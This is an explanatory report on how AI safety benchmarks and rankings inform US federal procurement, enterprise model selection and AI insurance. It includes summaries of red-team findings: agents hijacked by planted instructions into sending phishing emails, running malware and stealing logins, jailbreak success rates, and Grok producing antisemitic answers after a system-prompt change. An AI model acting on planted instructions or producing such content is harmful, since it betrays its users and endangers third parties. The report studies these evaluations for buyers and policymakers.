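Rankings are more reliable than a list of reversals suggests, because large differences between models usually remained when the grader or questions changed. DeepSeek V3 came last under all of Zhang's wordings, and its rate was always at least 5 points above the next worst. Gemma 2 stayed near the top in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study under every combination they ranked. A buyer can use a ranking to rule out the worst models with much more confidence than to choose between third and fourth place.

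However, the evidence that the top and bottom positions are stable comes mostly from studies that changed how they questioned or graded the models, not the models themselves. R1 went from last to first when DeepSeek added its controls, and Nova 2 Lite went from the lower half of Cisco's list to the top when the attacks changed. A position at the top or bottom is therefore good evidence only if the buyer will use roughly the system the publisher tested and face roughly the same kind of attacker.

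The largest swings also exaggerate what usually happens. The gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results can widen but never shrink as researchers add more wordings, and a typical pair of wordings differs by less. Similarly, *SafetyRepro* includes combinations of settings that publishers may never have used together. Someone who chose a configuration in good faith would often get the same verdict as most other configurations give, although a vendor with a product to promote might search for a configuration that gives a different one.

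Disagreement between graders also does not show that any of them is wrong. A scorer that flags any engagement with a dangerous topic measures something different from one that flags only usable instructions. A school might want the first and a security firm the second. Zhang similarly concludes that the benchmarks are underspecified and not necessarily inaccurate. But differences caused by rewording an instruction without meaning to change its strictness are harder to defend, because no buyer could have a reason to prefer one result.

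None of these studies reran a current commercial ranking with a different setup. Most tested the benchmarks that rankings are built from, often on small or older models, and none included GPT-6.2 Astra or the other newest models that publishers now rank. MLCommons gives a general warning about uncertainty but doesn't specify which of its grades would change. Publishers could find out part of this without questioning the models again, by regrading stored answers as Zhang did for the six models.

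## How do safety scores enter government purchasing?

In the United States, safety scores mostly reach federal buyers in documents that AI companies write about their own models. Since December 2025, agencies buying a large language model have had to request these documents, and they may use them to compare bids. They do not have to ask how the company ran its tests. The government also tests models itself, on a platform where agencies can try products before buying and in published evaluations of Chinese models. No public record shows that a score has decided a federal purchase.

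### The memo behind the paperwork

In July 2025, amid a dispute about political bias in AI, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and truthful when asked for facts. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, implemented the order with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to collect enough information from each vendor to check compliance.

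Neither principle covers safety in general. A truthful, neutral model could still help someone build a weapon or obey an attacker's instructions hidden in an email. Safety scores enter purchasing incidentally, because developers tend to publish them in the same documents as their accuracy and bias results.

The memo has two tiers. Under the minimum tier, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report biased answers, and the developer's model, system or data cards. Vought notes that these cards often include benchmark scores. Agencies do not have to request the settings behind those scores, such as the grader, the number of attack attempts, or whether filters were on.

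This is a serious gap if anyone compares two bidders' cards, because an official with only the minimum documents couldn't tell whether both companies ran their tests the same way.

Agencies may ask for more if they think a planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that public-facing chatbots might. This enhanced tier covers much of what the cards leave out:

- system prompts, especially on how the model should answer when the facts are unclear
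- the kinds of output that filters block
- red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests
- changes that a reseller has made to the developer's model

The item on resellers matters because agencies often buy AI through a reseller or as part of a larger software product. If the seller has added its own filters, system prompt or extra training, the developer's card describes a different system from the one the agency gets. Vought acknowledges that how much the seller can disclose depends on whether the developer cooperates.

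Even the enhanced tier is mainly about bias. Vendors explain their methods for bias tests, but the memo mentions only scores, not methods, for benchmarks of helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. The red-teaming item concerns biased answers, so an agency worried about weapons or hacking would have to write its own questions.

A footnote in the memo says agencies may use the disclosures in the cards to evaluate offers as well as to check compliance, provided the solicitation lists relevant evaluation factors. An agency that lists safety testing as a factor could therefore rank bidders partly on the scores in their cards. The memo contains no method for making those scores comparable.

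There is a reasonable case for keeping the minimum tier light, because every extra document takes vendors time and Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. But naming the grader and the number of attempts would not reveal such data, and a developer that has run a test already knows both.

The memo exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

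### What the Energy Department added

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter dated 8 May, turns the memo into contract language. It took effect immediately and applies where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. It does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

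The letter's testing requirements go well beyond the memo's. Staff must assess an AI system's likely impact before inviting bids, and high-impact systems need approval from the department's chief AI officer, lawyers and cybersecurity staff. Solicitations should include minimum accuracy thresholds and criteria for judging how well a bidder reduces risk. The system must be tested for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness before use.

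The attached contract clause also gives officials access to more of the configuration. The table compares it with the two tiers of the memo.

| Information | Memo, minimum tier | Memo, enhanced tier | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Often in the cards | Bias, helpfulness, honesty, accuracy | Bias, accuracy and neutrality results on request |
| Test methods | No | For bias tests | For the same tests, on request |
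| System prompt | No | Agency may ask | On request |
| Filters | No | Kinds of output blocked | Safety policies on request, notice of material changes |
| Attack testing | No | Red-teaming for bias | Pre-deployment red-teaming on request |
| Reseller's changes | No | Agency may ask | On request |

Most of the useful entries in the last column are available only if an official asks for them. The clause also requires vendors to provide their methods for bias, accuracy and neutrality tests, but only "information sufficient to describe" red-teaming. A vendor could perhaps meet the red-teaming requirement with a paragraph that omits how long the attackers tried or what counted as success.

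Two other terms address scores going out of date. Vendors must give advance notice of material changes to the model, its safety policies or its content moderation, and must check each year that the system still complies. An official who has relied on a card would at least learn that the product has changed since the developer tested it.

### GSA's contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA) handles central purchasing for the federal government, so its terms reach further than one department's. The first public draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, would have let the government use its own benchmarks to test a contractor's system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chose. Contractors would have had to provide the tools for running those tests automatically.

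Under the draft, the government would test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", with the same filters and system prompt that employees would have. This avoids the main weakness of relying on cards, because the results would apply to the product the agency was buying.

GSA had no duty to disclose its data or methods, so a contractor with a bad result might not have been able to tell whether the product or the grader was at fault. Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, but withholding the grader's name or the failure threshold is harder to justify.

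The draft also barred systems from refusing government requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Most published rankings reward refusals, so an agency could have picked a model for its high refusal score and then found that those refusals breached the vendor's contract.

Contractors objected strongly to the draft, though mostly for other reasons. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) lists objections to the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components and the unlimited licence it gave the government. GSA published a revised draft in June, but Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major complaints, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

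The clause has been in force since 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's standard rules that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley Rein reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of standing contracts, on 6 November. The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses AI internally.

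Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government kept its right to run automated assessments of models for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing. It may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens safety guardrails. The policy mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

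GSA's own tests could now matter more to a vendor than any public ranking, because a bad result could lead directly to a suspension. But the clause sets no pass mark, so a vendor can't know in advance which results would lead to one.

### Trying models before buying them

GSA also runs USAi, a free platform that gives federal employees access to several companies' models so that agencies can compare them before buying. It launched in August 2025 and a month later offered models from OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

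Before listing a model on USAi, GSA staff test its safety, such as whether it produces hate speech, test how well it answers questions, and red-team it. Employees can then use the models in their daily work and compare them head to head. GSA tells users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores so that they don't "blindly trust what comes out of the market", its chief information officer, David Shive, said in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). Each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and GSA cannot see other agencies' usage data.

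USAi could help a buyer more than a public league table, because employees see how a model handles their own work. The scores are harder to judge, because neither Shive nor GSA's launch statement explained how GSA calculates a bias score or how large a difference between two models must be to be meaningful. Shive said only that GSA uses controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) together with commercial tools. A good result on USAi also applies only to the model as USAi serves it, which may differ from the product a reseller later delivers.

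In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with CAISI, the government's AI testing body, that could address some of this. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in real users' workflows on USAi. The two bodies also plan guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. The announcement contains no deadlines or commitment to publish scores, so it is hard to say how much the agreement will help agencies.

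### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its best-known evaluation, which was not part of any purchase. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

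One security test measured agent hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than those based on the American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The "12 times" ratio does not show how often the attacks worked on either system. It could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. Someone deciding whether to let an agent read the office's email needs both rates, because even the safer system might fail too often.

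The testers did report rates for the other headline result. When they used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and that the weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested three models from one company, and those results can't support a claim about all foreign AI.

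Anyone who wants DeepSeek off government devices can cite Lutnick's statement and the two headline numbers, but the campaign for a ban began before the evaluation. Members of Congress introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices in February 2025, almost eight months earlier, when the main worry was that the company's app sends data to China.

### The dispute over the result

Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, attacked the evaluation in his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He argued that the government was wrong to call DeepSeek's models "adversary AI" when the company had released them for anyone to download and run. He accepted that DeepSeek's app and online service send prompts to servers in China and that this is a real problem, but said it doesn't affect people who run the model on their own computers.

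This is correct, and a buyer should keep the two risks apart, but it doesn't refute the security findings, which came from the downloaded models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the model weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. That can apply only to the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

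A better objection is that CAISI's comparison may have been uneven. CAISI ran downloaded DeepSeek models, which lacked the official service's filters, while the closed American models may have had theirs, so filters could account for part of the gap between 94% and 8%.

That part could be large, since DeepSeek's risk controls stopped most of R1's unsafe answers under attack in the company's own tests. Those tests used different questions and attacks, but they still give reason to doubt that the official service would also have scored 94%.

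Some evidence from a later model suggests that the official service adds little protection. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official programming interface and succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain it tested. If that interface had filters, they did little to stop these attacks.

The fairest comparison in CAISI's evaluation would be between DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, the only American model tested whose weights anyone can download. NIST's summary gives a single figure for the American models, but TechRepublic put their range at 5% to 12%, against 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's. If gpt-oss was in the American range, filters on the American models explain little of the gap, because a downloaded copy of gpt-oss has none either.

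The uneven comparison may still be the relevant one for a federal agency. An agency is unlikely to send its data to DeepSeek's servers in China, so it would choose between an American company's filtered service and a DeepSeek model that it ran itself. CAISI's result is good evidence that the DeepSeek model would be much easier to abuse if the agency added no protection. Cisco had found R1 similarly weak in January 2025. CAISI did not test a DeepSeek model behind a good filter, so its result is weaker evidence about that option.

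Critics can also question whether CAISI is a neutral judge. It answers to the Commerce Department, and the administration's AI plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Its name changed in the autumn of 2026, after Trump told agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center's duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing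 The Information.

A body with those duties has a motive to find American models better. This doesn't show that its numbers are wrong, but it makes disclosure more important, because disclosure lets outsiders who doubt the tester repeat the test. CAISI's later evaluations are more reassuring on this point.

### Two later evaluations

CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured capability and cost, so it does not update the security findings on the older models. But CAISI (2026) described in some detail how it ran the model. It used the developer's recommended settings, including the system prompt and the maximum level of reasoning, and named the agent software and the limits on how much text the model could process. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Matching a published score is an easy way to rule out a bad installation.

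The evaluation also shows why an agency should be careful with a vendor's card. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it was about eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which were private. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result. DeepSeek's scores may all have been accurate, but a bidder can still make its model look better than it is by choosing which tests to report.

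Some of the results favoured DeepSeek. On five of seven benchmarks, its V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. In 2025 CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. A tester looking only for bad news about Chinese models would probably not have published the change.

In July 2026 CAISI assessed security again, this time for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) openly states that the security tests ran the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public would use them, and the Chinese models with no added filters, as a customer might run them. CAISI did not use Z.ai's own service and warned that results there could differ, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

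The findings were mixed:

- **Hijacking.** None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated system that kept searching for new attacks, though not as long as the American closed models.
- **Hacking.** It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a software flaw.
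- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than the American ones.

The hacking results show how a single safety score can mislead. GLM-5.2 would have ranked among the safer models on a benchmark made only of openly malicious requests, but at the bottom on the exploit tasks. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove all its refusals, so the scores are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

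The hijacking result also counts against Lutnick's generalisation about foreign AI. GLM-5.2 is Chinese and had no added filters, yet all the public attacks failed. These attacks may have differed from those CAISI used on DeepSeek in 2025, so the two results do not show how much safer GLM-5.2 is.

CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's capability scores, a check it also used in the V4 Pro evaluation. It could not do the same for security or safeguards because Z.ai had published no scores for them. Outsiders therefore have to trust CAISI's graders and private questions more on safety than on mathematics.

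### Has a score ever decided a purchase?

The best-documented exclusions did not depend on safety scores. Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products in February 2025, months before CAISI's evaluation. It cited the data the products collect and the possibility that a foreign government could demand that data. Jailbreak tests don't measure this risk, because a model with perfect safeguards can still send data abroad.

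Rules in Britain and the European Union don't give safety rankings a formal role in purchasing either. British procurement guidance offers buyers optional questions about how bidders use AI, but sets no minimum safety score. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their evaluation methods and results for regulators. Developers must give less information to companies that build on their models, and it doesn't have to include the evaluation results, so a public agency buying from one of those companies may never see them.

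The closest public case in the United States involves xAI's chatbot Grok, and an incident triggered it. Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers in 2025 after someone apparently added an instruction to its system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. In September 2025, FedScoop reported that Grok seemed to be in line for a major GSA deal but was still under review. GSA announced an agreement with xAI later that month. A card describing the underlying model would not have warned buyers about an instruction the company added later, so buyers have good reason to ask for the system prompt and for notice when it changes.

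The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that scores don't matter. Agencies keep most records of how they compare bids confidential, and the footnote in Vought's memo allows them to include test results in their criteria. A score could have changed who won a contract without anyone outside the agency knowing, including the company that lost.

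## How do companies use safety scores to choose AI vendors?

Companies mostly use public scores early in a purchase, to cut a long list of AI models to a few that they then test themselves. Surveys have asked buyers about benchmarks in general but not about safety scores, so it is unclear how much a safety score affects the final choice. A score also applies to a model as the publisher configured it, but the company will add its own instructions, data and tools.

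### Where a score enters a purchase

A company typically draws up a shortlist, sends the vendors a security questionnaire, tries the remaining products in a pilot, negotiates a contract, and reviews the product once it is in use. Public safety scores fit most naturally into shortlisting, when the company has many candidates and no test results of its own.

Scores can come up again in the questionnaire a buyer sends to vendors. eWeek advised procurement and security teams to ask vendors for current evaluation results, any independent tests, incident-response procedures, and explanations of any material change to safety commitments. A buyer should also ask how the tester set up each test.

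In the pilot, the company can collect better evidence than any ranking provides. Microsoft, for example, offers a red-teaming tool that tests a customer's own system with more than 20 attack strategies.

By the contract stage, the main problem is that the model may change. In F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 45.20 for resistance to common attacks, while the earlier Grok 4.3 scored 70.28. A customer who chose Grok on the older score and accepted the upgrade would have a model much less resistant to those attacks. An uptime guarantee doesn't protect against such changes. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) describes a support agent that began sending about 14% of refund requests to the wrong queue after a silent model update, although the vendor had met its uptime target. The post doesn't name the company, so it only illustrates the risk.

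The average buying group has 14 members when a purchase includes generative AI features and seven when it doesn't, according to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*. Most members probably can't assess a test method, which may be part of why a single score appeals to them.

### Microsoft's safety leaderboard

Cloud companies sell access to many developers' models through online catalogues, and buyers see any rankings in a catalogue while they are choosing a model. Microsoft added safety leaderboards to its catalogue, now called Foundry, in June 2025. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) recommended them especially for regulated or high-risk fields such as healthcare, education and financial services.

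The leaderboards use three public benchmarks, which Microsoft runs with different filter settings:

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Microsoft's filters | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful answers to direct requests | Off | Lower |
| ToxiGen | Skill at recognising hate speech | Off | Higher |
| WMDP | Knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks | On | Lower |

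The main safety ranking depends only on HarmBench. Microsoft calls the result an attack success rate, but its testers send the requests plainly, so the figure measures how often a model gives harmful responses to plain requests. A buyer who took it for a measure of resistance to attackers would be overconfident. HarmBench may no longer distinguish between the best models, since the Stanford AIMS Lab lists it as saturated.

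The other two scores are also easy to misread, because a model can recognise hate speech very well and still write it, and a model that can answer hard chemistry questions may refuse to share the dangerous parts.

Microsoft warns in its documentation that no single benchmark represents a system's full safety, and that the scores may overestimate or underestimate safety in real use. Its leaderboards are still in preview, and Microsoft does not recommend them for production work. In its training unit, *Select models using benchmarks*, Microsoft teaches customers to compare two or three models side by side and then test them on their own data.

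A model's listing in Microsoft's Azure catalogue doesn't mean Microsoft has checked its safety. Microsoft says it has evaluated the models Azure sells directly, but not others in the catalogue, including Anthropic's.

Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) rightly criticises the Foundry rankings for leaving out bias and self-harm, testing only single messages, and giving no confidence intervals. Its objection that Microsoft turned its filters on for WMDP but off for the other benchmarks is weaker, because the filters don't target the subjects WMDP covers. Turning them off for HarmBench matters more to customers who will keep the filters on, since the score may understate the safety of their systems.

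### Security vendors, badges and a shared list of risks

Enkrypt AI sells protection for AI systems, and its article recommends its own leaderboard. There, Enkrypt has labelled Claude 3 Opus the "safest model to use" and converted a "NIST Risk Score" into a rating from 0 to 5. The score's name could lead a hurried buyer to think that NIST, rather than Enkrypt, had scored the model.

Firms that sell defences usually have useful knowledge of how attacks work, but they also gain when a ranking makes models look unsafe without extra protection. TELUS Digital's *GenAI safety (GAS) model benchmark* (2026) advertises that all 34 models it tested were exploitable, with attack success rates from 1.3% to 92.9%. The range is more useful to a buyer than the headline claim, because the claim applies equally to the best and worst models.

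Safety scores also appear in other companies' products. Kilo Code, a coding tool, now shows Enkrypt's risk scores on its model cards, next to each model's completion rate and cost per attempt. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, grades more than 40 models from A to F, with separate grades for areas such as privacy, security and reliability. These scores and grades are quick to read, but they leave out how the model was configured when it was tested.

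The Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, the list of risks that Artificial Analysis released with its Safety Index, could help buyers notice what a score leaves out. The taxonomy is much broader than the index:

| Risk area | Examples in the taxonomy | Covered by the index at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive hacking, malicious tool calls, extraction of safety policies | Offensive hacking only |
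| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons, non-consensual sexual imagery | All except the imagery |
| Data protection | Disclosure of personal information or training data, model theft | None |
| Human-AI interaction | Deception, dark patterns, sycophancy | None |
| Bias | Profiling, marginalisation | None |

Artificial Analysis plans to extend the index, but for now a buyer who sees it alongside the taxonomy might assume that a high score covers all five areas. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of questions for the questionnaire and the pilot.

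### What buyers say and what they do

The most direct evidence on company buyers comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. For *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and interviewed more than two dozen buyers. Buyers increasingly used external benchmarks such as LM Arena as a first filter, then relied on internal tests, trials and employee feedback. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy in their choice of model.

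A second survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), covered 100 executives at large companies. Of these, 65% preferred an established supplier when it offered a suitable product, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. A safety score would have to outweigh all these advantages to change such a buyer's mind.

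Both surveys warrant some caution. The firm has invested in OpenAI and in LMArena, which produces the ranking named in the first survey. The second survey's sample was not random and may over-represent companies that are advanced in using AI.

Academic researchers have less stake in the answer, but they have studied fewer people. For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, policy and product jobs in the United States. Everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but scores ruled models out more often than they qualified them. One software developer said, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" over a benchmark. Another participant, who built safety tests, found public benchmarks unsuitable because his company defined safety by its own policy.

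For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam about how they select models. Even technical staff struggled to interpret raw scores, and interviewees said that seeing the scores would make them more inclined to pick the top-scoring model. These were public employees, but there is little reason to expect company staff to find the scores easier to interpret.

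Other people's advice may matter more than rankings. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*, and seven said they chose models mainly on recommendations from peers. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Eight researchers can't represent corporate buyers, but if specialists often ignore leaderboards, a procurement team might too.

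Buyers may also get advice from chatbots. Channel Dive reported on a survey of 521 decision-makers in which more than half of business buyers said they had dropped a vendor after AI pointed out a shortcoming. A safety ranking could influence a buyer this way even if the buyer never read it, though the reported results don't show how often the shortcoming concerned safety.

The evidence so far is buyers' own accounts of how they choose. Data on their actual choices comes mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that users adopt improved models quickly, with demand settling within a few weeks. *State of AI* (2026) compared prices with usage and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This seems to conflict with executives' statements that price has become much more important, but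 the executives and OpenRouter's users are different groups of buyers, and a comparison across models can't isolate the effect of price.

Neither OpenRouter study looked at safety scores. A direct test would compare a model's usage before and after a publisher changed the model's safety score, controlling for changes in price and quality.

### Two votes and a first place

LM Arena, the ranking that Wang and colleagues mention, measures which answers people prefer, not which are safe. Users see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for one. The site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, turns the votes into a score θ for each model using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

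probability that model A beats model B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how much model rankings depend on a few votes. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores. Removing two of 57,477 votes, or about 0.003%, changed which model came first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4.

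The researchers presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, warned that buyers can't assume a top-ranked model will keep outperforming the others once they deploy it (MIT, *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, 2026).

The result is less alarming than the percentage makes it seem, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes. Removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The two leaders were also nearly tied, so a company that picked the wrong one would have lost little. In the same check on professional basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, the leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes were removed.

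Most safety rankings count harmful answers to fixed requests rather than votes, so the 0.003% figure doesn't apply to them. But close scores are a problem in both kinds of ranking. In F5's August table, the security scores of 98.01, 97.62 and 97.40 were too close for a buyer to choose between those models by rank.

### The tested model and the deployed product

Most rankings test a model without the system prompt, documents and tools that a company will add. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, says in *Command A* (2025) that much of what counts as safe behaviour varies between deployments. The relevant risks also vary. Invented facts, for example, matter a great deal in a summary of search results but may not matter in creative writing, according to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025).

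Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Rankings of models fine-tuned for specialist fields are particularly unstable. However, Wang, Kahl and Xu report that large companies have moved away from fine-tuning towards writing better prompts and sending different tasks to different models. So for most buyers, prompts, documents and tools probably account for more of the difference between the tested model and the product than fine-tuning does.

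Some publishers bring their tests closer to a buyer's needs. TELUS Digital set up the 34 models it tested as production-style assistants before attacking them. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, adjusts its ranking by industry and lists "non-negotiables" such as security requirements separately. A certification such as AIUC-1 tests the buyer's own product, but neither of these approaches does.

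Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and freezes lost cards. It is choosing between two hypothetical models, A and B, which rank 9th and 12th of 30 on a public safety list. Given 400 direct harmful requests, A answered 4% harmfully and B answered 7%. This 3-point gap is about as large as its margin of error, so A's lead could be chance. The other published facts vary in how much they help:

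| Published fact | Does it bear on the bank's assistant? |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | A little. Few customers will ask for help with a weapon, but a very high rate would be a warning. |
| Copyright violations, knowledge of dangerous subjects | Hardly at all. |
| Skill at recognising hate speech | Only if the bank uses the model to screen messages. |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Partly. The test requests usually sound dangerous, unlike questions about fees. |
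| Success of attacks in long conversations | Yes, because a fraudster can keep trying. |
| Success of planted instructions against agents | Yes, if the tested agents had similar tools. |
| Model version, filters and access route | Yes. They show whether the publisher tested the service the bank would buy. |
| Safety grade of the developer | Partly. It may reflect how the developer handles incidents, but not how the assistant answers. |

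The bank most needs to know whether the assistant ever shows one customer another's balance, quotes the wrong fee, or freezes a card for an impostor, and no public list includes these facts.

To find out, the bank could build the assistant with each model and run the same 500 test conversations through both. If A mishandled 12 conversations and B mishandled 3, their failure rates would be 2.4% and 0.6%, and B would be the better choice despite its lower ranking. But if real conversations were as hard as the tests, B would still mishandle about 6,000 of every million. The bank might reasonably reject both models, or let the assistant answer questions without giving it access to accounts.

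### Public scores as a first filter

The main argument for using public scores is that they save the buyer work. If the bank ran 500 conversations on each of 30 models, its staff would have 15,000 to review. Using public scores to cut the list to five models first would reduce that to 2,500. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of an expert meeting on openness and safety, similarly treats safety leaderboards as proxies that can inform the choice of a model.

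Inaccurate scores can still work as a filter if they put models in roughly the right order. Koyejo supports this in *Compass and certificate* with an older result from image recognition. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order barely changed. Koyejo cautions that this shows only that a stable order is possible, because developers who train for a particular test can distort the order as well as the scores.

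Using a safety ranking as a first filter is easier to defend if the company then runs a pilot, where it can catch a bad model that got through. It can't catch a good model that the ranking wrongly excluded, because it never tests the excluded models. Buyers should therefore use a ranking to drop the clearly worst models rather than to keep only the top three, especially when the scores are close.

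Even a very low safety score can be a poor reason to reject an open-weight model if the company plans to add filters, as DeepSeek-R1's results with and without risk controls showed. A company seriously considering such a model should test it with those filters before ruling it out.

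## How do insurers use test results to price or refuse AI cover?

Specialist insurers use tests mainly to decide which AI systems they will cover. One of them, AIUC, also says its prices depend on the results. Its scheme tests the customer's own system and does not rely on a public ranking. Many general insurers have sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and those exclusions apply however well a model scores.

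### How an insurer sets a price

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. The price starts from the expected loss, which is how often a loss occurs times how much it costs on average. The insurer then adds a loading, an extra amount for uncertainty:

premium = (loss frequency × average cost of a loss) + loading

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 similar customer-service assistants and expects 20 claims a year, averaging $150,000 each. The expected loss per policy is 2% of $150,000, or $3,000. With a loading of half that amount, the premium is $4,500. But if the insurer knew only that the claim frequency was between 1% and 5%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $1,500 to $7,500, and the insurer would probably base the premium on a figure near the top of that range. A good test could therefore make cover cheaper just by narrowing the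 range.

Insurers normally estimate both numbers from past claims, but there are few for AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how ordinary liability and cyber policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Because nobody labelled these as AI losses, they are of little use for pricing AI cover.

Lawsuits are a partial substitute. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. But when lawsuits increase that quickly, last year's average is a poor guide to next year's losses. The Royal Gazette quoted an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re who asked whether insurers should look at the lawsuits or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test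 them".

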